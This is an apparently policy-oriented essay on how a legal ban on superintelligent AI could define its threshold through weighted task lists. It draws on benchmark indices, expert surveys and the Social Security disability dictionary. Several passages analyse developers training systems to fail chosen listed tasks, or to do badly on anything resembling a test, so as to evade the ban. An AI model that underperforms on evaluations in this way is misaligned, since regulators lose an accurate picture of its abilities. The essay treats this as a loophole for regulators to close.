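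The single number $C$ predicts scores quite well, accounting for an average of 81 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But with $\alpha = 1$, a model with a capability of 3 would score 88 percent on a benchmark of difficulty 1 and 12 percent on one of difficulty 5. So even if one number captured everything about an AI system, the choice of list could still decide whether the system passed.

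Under these assumptions, the choice between an easy list and a hard one mostly affects when AI would qualify as superintelligent. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were gaining about 0.55 units of capability a year. At that rate, AI would reach any given score about 22 months later on a benchmark that was one unit harder and had the same $\alpha$. If the law used the harder benchmark, a ban on development could take effect nearly two years too late.

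Ho and colleagues' index also depends on how finely benchmarks are divided. They warn that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would have nearly the same effect as doubling its weight.

### Where the best models differ

Epoch AI uses Ho and colleagues' method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 164. Astra set a record of 170 when only the mathematics benchmarks were counted, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on the software benchmarks alone. A regulator who cared mainly about AI writing the next generation of AI would probably prefer the software list and so rank Anthropic ahead of OpenAI.

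Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1's score was 166 by October 23, 2026. The index is updated continuously, so the change presumably came from new test results and not from a change in the model. A two-point change does not matter to most readers, but it would matter to a company whose product was one point below a legal limit.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that ordinary benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train their models for these benchmarks. They wanted to judge the models by the standards they would apply to a colleague. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent on the staff's work, so in this case the models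 were close both there and on the index.

But when Hong tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, even the two that led the index fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees. A law based on benchmark scores could therefore cover a model that a law based on performance in this kind of work would not.

The office results need some caution because the October test had 11 tasks, so a single task could move a model's average by up to nine points, and because the tasks come from one small organization. But Ho and colleagues also found signs in older models that companies specialize. Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability would predict, and worse on a test of identifying where photographs were taken. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

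Narrowing the list can also make a system seem closer to qualifying when the judgment doesn't rely on test scores. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. Mollick notes that this excludes physical work and dealing with people, and therefore most complete jobs. By this definition, Mollick considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. Someone whose list included managing a shop or negotiating a lease would presumably judge it to be further from AGI.

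### "Every task" and "all occupations"

Experts can give very different forecasts for two lists that should amount to the same thing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked one group of AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. They asked another group, of 774 researchers, when machines would be able to do all occupations better and more cheaply, and that combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2116.

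An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. The date forecast for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but it was 69 years later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar gap in another survey, from 2016, in which 352 researchers gave a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task within 45 years and of the full automation of labor within 122 years.

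This may be partly because the surveys prompted people to think about different things. The researchers who forecast the automation of all occupations had just considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. A surgeon's hardest day is easy to picture, whereas "every task" may bring to mind many small, separate pieces of work.

The dates are now mainly of historical interest, since AI has advanced so much since 2023. But the gap between them matters for a law that relies on expert judgment. S. 2938 refers to "domains or tasks", and a panel that started with domains might reach a different verdict from one that started with tasks, even from the same test results.

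More precise wording helps with some of this. In a 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents answered questions about machines that could do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That wording specifies what share of tasks the machines must do and whom they must outperform, but respondents still have to imagine the tasks and decide how to count them.

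### When the threshold is close to 100 percent

The evidence on correlations is more reassuring for some thresholds than for others. To see why, suppose that capability is a single number and that every task has a *passing point*, the level at which a system starts to beat the human comparator. The system's share is then the total weight of the tasks whose passing points it has reached.

A list might have 20 equally weighted tasks, 18 with passing points between 2 and 3, one at 4 and the hardest at 6. AI would first win more than half of the tasks somewhere between 2 and 3, and would reach 95 percent at 4, when it had won 19 of the 20.

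If the regulator doubles the weight of the hardest task, the total rises from 20 units to 21. AI still passes a "most" test on the same date, because a majority still takes 11 of the easier tasks. But the other 19 tasks now make up only 90.5 percent of the total, so AI doesn't reach 95 percent until its capability is 6. At 0.55 units of capability a year, that delays the verdict by more than three and a half years.

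If correlation between the tasks means that AI starts to beat people at the bulk of them at about the same time, reasonable lists and weights will give the same verdict under a "most" rule, except during a fairly short period. The same is true of an "essentially all" rule only if AI also starts to beat people at the hardest tasks at about that time, because a high threshold depends on the few tasks that AI masters last.

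The correlations are also least informative about those tasks. A year of running a business, lasting memory and long negotiations are largely missing from the benchmarks, partly because they are slow and expensive to test. A system could be far ahead of people on every benchmark in these studies and still stay below 95 percent because of a handful of such tasks.

Disputes over weights are therefore less likely to change the verdict under the "most" condition in S. 2938 than under the Future of Life Institute's "essentially all cognitive tasks". Someone drafting a law with the stricter phrase could spend less time on the thousands of tasks where AI will probably overtake humans at about the same time, and more on the few where it is likely to overtake them last. If those few carry more than 5 percent of the total weight, a system that fails them all will stay below a 95 percent threshold however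 good it is at everything else.

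## Whether a list in law stays valid, and who may change it

A legislature that chose those last few tasks well would still have to decide whether anyone could change them later. A fixed list gives fair notice, because an engineer can read it before starting work and know what the law forbids. That matters when the penalty is up to 20 years in prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people would have to guess at its meaning, and the Constitution forbids Congress from punishing an act that was legal when somebody did it.

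With a fixed list, however, developers also know which tasks to train for, and under a ban they would train a system to fail some of them. Suppose a law lists 100 equally weighted tasks, and a company could build a system that wins them all. If the threshold is 95 percent, the company can stay legal by making the system fail six tasks, and it will pick the six its customers care about least. At 80 percent the system has to fail 21 tasks, and under a "more than half" rule it has to fail 50. A ban on AI that wins "essentially all" tasks is therefore the easiest to evade.

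A regulator who can revise the list can replace the six neglected tasks with others. But the same regulator could add tasks that no AI system can do, or that every system can, and so decide whether a system counts as superintelligent. Revision also weakens fair notice. If a company starts training a system in January and the regulator changes the list in June, the company may find in September that it has built something illegal. A sensible law would judge the training by January's list and any later use by the list in force at the time of that use. Nobody would go to prison for training that was legal when it began, but the company might have to switch off the system.

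### A list of jobs that nobody has revised since 1991

US disability law has relied on a list of occupations for decades. The Social Security Administration pays benefits to adults who can't do any substantial work that exists in "significant numbers" in the national economy, so its officials need to know which jobs exist and what they require. Their main source is the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which describes more than 12,000 occupations. The Department of Labor last revised it in 1991 and hasn't updated 80 percent of its titles since 1977, according to *Vocational Testimony in Disability Adjudication*.

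The Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Occupational Information in Disability Determinations* (2025) sets out the five steps of the test:

1. Officials deny the claim if the person earns more than a set amount, which was $1,620 a month for most people in 2025.
2. They deny it unless the person has a severe impairment that has lasted or should last at least a year, or that will probably end in death.
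3. They compare the impairment with an official list of medical conditions. If it meets the criteria for a listed condition, or is medically equal to one, they approve the claim.
4. Otherwise they assess what the person can still do, such as lifting, sitting or following instructions. They deny the claim if the person could still do a job held in the past five years.
5. They ask whether the person could adjust to any other work, given their age, education and experience. They deny the claim if the answer is yes and approve it if the answer is no.

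At step five it doesn't matter whether any employer has a vacancy or would hire the claimant. Tables in the regulations settle the simpler cases. For example, a 56-year-old with little schooling and no skills who can only do sedentary work counts as disabled, but a 30-year-old with the same limits doesn't, even if they can't read. The tables are based on a count of about 200 unskilled sedentary occupations from a 1966 publication. More often the claimant doesn't fit a table exactly, and officials can then generally support a denial by naming three occupations the person could do.

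Officials have therefore been able to deny benefits by citing jobs that had almost disappeared. Robert Heard, a 47-year-old electrician, had tremors and halting speech after two strokes. The Press Herald reported that a vocational expert told the judge Heard could work as a nut sorter, a dowel inspector or an egg processor. "Machines do it now," Heard said. In 2022, step five accounted for 35.8 percent of denials in the program for insured workers and 44.2 percent of adult denials in the program for people with low incomes, though most of those denials presumably rested on jobs that do exist.

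A 2011 study commissioned by the agency itself had already found at least five obsolete jobs in the dictionary, according to *Update on Obsolete Jobs* (Krause, 2023). *Update on Obsolete Jobs (Again)* (Krause, 2024) reports that courts increasingly found jobs obsolete too, such as tube operator, a worker who sends messages through pneumatic tubes.

In June 2024 the Social Security Administration told its officials to stop citing 114 occupations at step five. Its *Isolated Occupations We Will Not Use to Support a “Not Disabled” Finding* explains how staff chose them. They looked for occupations with fewer than 1,000 workers in each of nine regions of the country in 2020, 2021 and 2022. They found 35 in the modern classification, which correspond to 114 titles in the dictionary. The titles include telegrapher and reptile farmer, but also astronomer and historian, because the method finds rare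 jobs whether or not they are obsolete.

It also missed nut sorters, because the employment figures cover 867 broad occupations and a job title that hardly anyone holds can go unnoticed in a large category. The Social Security Administration dealt with nut sorter, tube operator and 11 other titles separately. Under its *Guidance Regarding the Citation of Certain Occupations at Step Five*, officials can cite one of these jobs only if a vocational expert gives evidence that the job, as people do it now, still exists in significant numbers and that the claimant could do it.

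The agency made both changes through internal messages, without amending the regulations. The messages had a retention date of May 28, 2026, but neither was on the Social Security Administration's list of archived messages in mid-November, so both still seem to be in force.

### Why the replacement has stalled

Since 2012 the agency has spent more than $300 million on a replacement, based mainly on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of job requirements. The survey results published in 2024 cover 477 occupations and include mental and cognitive demands, which the dictionary lacks. The agency expected to start using the new system in 2016. According to the Social Security Administration's *Occupational Information System (OIS) Project*, the agency still needs new regulations and a finished software tool, and it paused work on the tool in 2021.

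The planned regulation combined the new data with a much more controversial change to how a claimant's age counts. Critics warned that hundreds of thousands of people could lose benefits. The administration abandoned the whole rule in November 2025, according to Government Executive's *Social Security occupational data update appears stalled after agency drops regulatory overhaul* (2025). Michelle Spadafore, a lawyer for disabled claimants in New York, thought stopping the rule was worth a delay in updating the data. The National Taxpayers Union wants the update and argues that most workers today are better able to move to a new job.

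The agency's plans for 2026 didn't include the rule, according to the Empire Justice Center's *SSA Announces Its 2026 Regulatory Agenda*. In October 2026 the agency clarified how officials should treat people who can do only some kinds of sedentary work, but this didn't replace the dictionary. Newsroom America's *Social Security Updates Disability and Appeals Policy Instructions* (2026) summarizes the change.

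### How far the comparison with AI holds

A law can keep relying on a list long after updates to the list have stopped. The Department of Labor replaced the Dictionary of Occupational Titles with O*NET in 1998, but the Social Security Administration kept using the dictionary because it decided that O*NET didn't describe physical demands in enough detail. A ban that cited one numbered release of O*NET could also end up relying on an outdated list. If it cited the current release instead, the database's managers could accidentally change a criminal law, for example by raising the minimum share of workers who must find a task relevant.

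Revision also becomes harder once people can predict who will lose from it. The Congressional Research Service points out that new job data would hurt some disability claimants and help others. Claimants who can do only jobs that no longer exist would gain, while those who can do only modern jobs would lose. AI companies could work out just as easily how a new list would affect their products, and they have far more money to spend on lobbying than these claimants do.

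An obsolete job can decide a disability claim because officials need to find only about three jobs that the person could do, but one obsolete task among O*NET's 18,838 would hardly affect the share of tasks an AI system can do. For AI, the greater danger is that the list leaves out important new tasks.

AI systems also change faster than job requirements. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that updating job requirements every five to ten years is enough, and its current round of data collection will take eight years. GPT-5 came about two years after GPT-4 and scored more than twice as high on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. A list of broad abilities might last a decade, but the test questions would need replacing much more often.

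A developer can choose what a system is bad at, whereas disabled people don't choose their impairments. A claimant who wins an appeal can receive back payments, but an engineer who wins one can't recover the years already spent in prison.

### Three ways to draft the list

Existing laws offer three models. The table adapts each to a ban on AI that wins more than half of all cognitive tasks.

| Method | Existing law | Sample clause |
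|---|---|---|
| Closed list that an authority may amend | Annex III of the EU's AI Act | "Cognitive task" means a task in the Schedule. The Secretary may add or remove tasks under the Schedule's ten headings. |
| List extended by similarity | US drug schedules and the Federal Analogue Act | "Cognitive task" means a task in the Schedule, or one substantially similar to it in difficulty and in the abilities it demands. |
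| General standard with examples | US disability law | "Cognitive task" means any task that depends mainly on mental ability, such as drafting a contract or diagnosing an illness. |

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, in eight areas. Companies can therefore see what the law covers. The European Commission can add a use only if it falls within one of those areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Either the European Parliament or the Council can block an addition.

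Adding a use to Annex III can only widen the law's reach, because each entry counts by itself, whereas copying this power into a superintelligence law that counts tasks could let additions narrow it. Each added task that a system fails lowers the share of tasks it passes. The power could therefore be used to release a particular company's product from the ban by adding tasks the product fails, even though a longer list looks stricter.

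Parliament or Congress could limit this power by fixing the weight of each heading. Suppose a heading is worth 10 percent of the total, so a system that wins three of its four tasks earns 7.5 points. If the Secretary adds four more tasks and the system fails them all, its score under that heading drops to 3.75. However many tasks the Secretary adds there, the total can't fall by more than 7.5 points.

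The US Controlled Substances Act lists drugs in five schedules, which the Attorney General can amend. Chemists used to get around the schedules by altering a banned drug slightly to make a legal one, so in 1986 Congress extended the law to substances meant for human consumption that are "substantially similar" to certain scheduled drugs in chemical structure and effect.

A similarity rule would be useful against a developer who trains a system around the listed tasks. If the system fails a listed test of alphabetizing nonsense words but easily alphabetizes surnames, a prosecutor could point to the second task. The similar task should replace the listed one rather than count in addition to it, because otherwise either side could find fifty tasks that resemble programming and add them all to the total.

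Similarity is hard to judge even in chemistry. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado found the analogue law too vague to apply to one drug because scientists disagreed about whether its structure was similar enough. Most courts have upheld the law, and in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew either that the substance was controlled or what features made it an analogue. Tasks have no molecular structure to compare, so a law might instead use Zhou and colleagues' 18 demand scales and treat two tasks as similar if they are within one level of each other on every scale, but experts would still argue about the ratings.

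A general standard with examples goes out of date most slowly, because it covers tasks that nobody had thought of when the law passed. In disability law, the standard is inability to do substantial work, and the medical conditions listed at step three are examples that satisfy it. Of the insured workers' claims that officials approved in 2022, 50.2 percent qualified at step three and 47.0 percent at step five. If the list of conditions had been closed, officials would have refused nearly half of them.

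American courts are less tolerant of this method when prison is at stake. The Armed Career Criminal Act gives long sentences to people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, which it defined to include burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives and any other crime with a serious potential risk of injury. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the last category because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime, estimate its risk and then guess how much risk was enough. Under the sample clause, the examples could show a court what kind of task counts, but the court would still have to imagine the full range of mental tasks and estimate the share on which a system outperforms people.

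For a law that counts tasks, the best of these options is probably a closed list with fixed headings and weights, plus a rule that allows a very similar task to be used in place of a listed one. The general standard suits a definition based on effect, such as the power to disempower humanity, because that kind of definition doesn't need a total.

### Who should choose

Congress can leave much of the work of updating a list to officials. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the Attorney General to add drugs temporarily to the schedules of controlled substances, because Congress had set conditions for doing so. A legislature therefore has to decide who will update a list as well as what goes on it.

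Aguilera Briones proposes a way to judge both, in the June 2026 paper that weighs rival definitions of AGI as public standards. It grades each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- **Testability:** whether competent people could apply the definition and agree on the result.
- **Breadth:** whether it requires success across different domains that somebody fixed beforehand, or on unfamiliar tasks.
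- **Autonomy:** whether it states clearly if the system has to act on its own. Either answer is acceptable.
- **Comparator:** whether it specifies the people or standard that the system must match.
- **Stability:** whether results stay comparable over time. Revisions should have version numbers and apply only to future results.

| Family of definitions | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparator | Stability |
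|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats humans at most tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Does most economically valuable work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of capability (Google DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human mental abilities (CHC) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learns new skills efficiently (ARC-AGI puzzles) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

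A further position, that AGI shouldn't have a single definition at all, gets a low grade for testability and no other grades.

The wording graded in the top row is almost the same as the "most domains or tasks" condition in S. 2938. The bill would do better on autonomy, because it separately requires a system to work on its own for long periods, but the other criticisms also apply to it.

None of the families gets a high grade for stability. CHC comes close because it is independent of the argument about AI. But somebody still has to adapt the human tests, weight the domains, set the conditions for testing memory and combine the scores, and those choices aren't independent of that argument. ARC-AGI's managers announced and justified a harder second version, but ARC-AGI misses the high grade because scores on that version can't be compared directly with scores on the first.

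An ungraded audit accompanies the grades and covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, who can check or appeal it, and who may revise it. The CHC test's authors certify its results, and there is no outside appeal yet. Microsoft and OpenAI's former expert panel would have provided better outside checking but given the public no right of appeal. Aguilera Briones also warns that moving the choice from a foreign laboratory to an unaccountable ministry at home would only change who controls the verdict.

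One person selected and graded the definitions, and nobody has yet tested whether other people would agree with the grades. The grades also measure how well a definition can settle a dispute. Aguilera Briones accepts that a rule meant to trigger protection early could reasonably tolerate more false alarms, so the criteria would carry different weights. A ban has to provide early protection as well as settle disputes in court, and the grades are a better guide to how a definition would work at trial than in a safety inspection.

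### Safeguards and their weaknesses

The simplest safeguard is to fix the weights before anyone knows the results. A regulator could publish them and apply them only to systems whose training starts afterwards, which would also give engineers fair notice. But people can guess the results. After GPT-5 scored ten out of ten for mathematics and zero for memory storage, anyone setting weights for its successor had a good idea which weights would help OpenAI. Setting the weights years ahead would reduce this problem but make them more likely to be wrong by the time anyone used them.

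Regulators can make it harder to train for a test by keeping the questions secret. They could still publish the headings, weights and pass mark, much as a learner driver knows which skills the examiner will test but not the route. This compromise works reasonably well when a company wants to pass. It works less well when a company wants to fail, because a system that has never seen the questions could still do badly on any that look like tests of memory storage. The questions also become less secret with use, since each test shows them to another system, often on the developer's own computers. Replacement questions may be easier or harder than the originals.

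A legislature that doesn't trust any single list could require several to agree. Suppose three lists each identify a dangerous system 90 percent of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous system covered | Harmless system covered |
|---|---|---|
| One list | 90% | 10% |
| At least two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% |

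Requiring all three lists to agree protects engineers very well but misses more than a quarter of dangerous systems. It also lets whoever controls one list veto the ban, and a developer can avoid the ban if its system fails just one list, whichever is easiest to fail. A two-out-of-three rule is better on both counts. But people who read the same research will tend to make the same mistakes in their lists, so the real improvement would be smaller than these figures suggest.

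The regulator could also publish all of a system's scores with the verdict. Anyone could then recalculate the total with other weights and see whether a change in the rules had made the difference. Aguilera Briones refuses to combine the five grades into one score for a similar reason: a single number would hide the disagreements. But a court would still need the total, and the published scores would show developers which abilities they could most easily weaken to stay below the threshold. Publication also doesn't guarantee that anybody will fix a bad list. The dictionary's entry for "nut sorter" was public, but the Social Security Administration didn't restrict its use until 2024.
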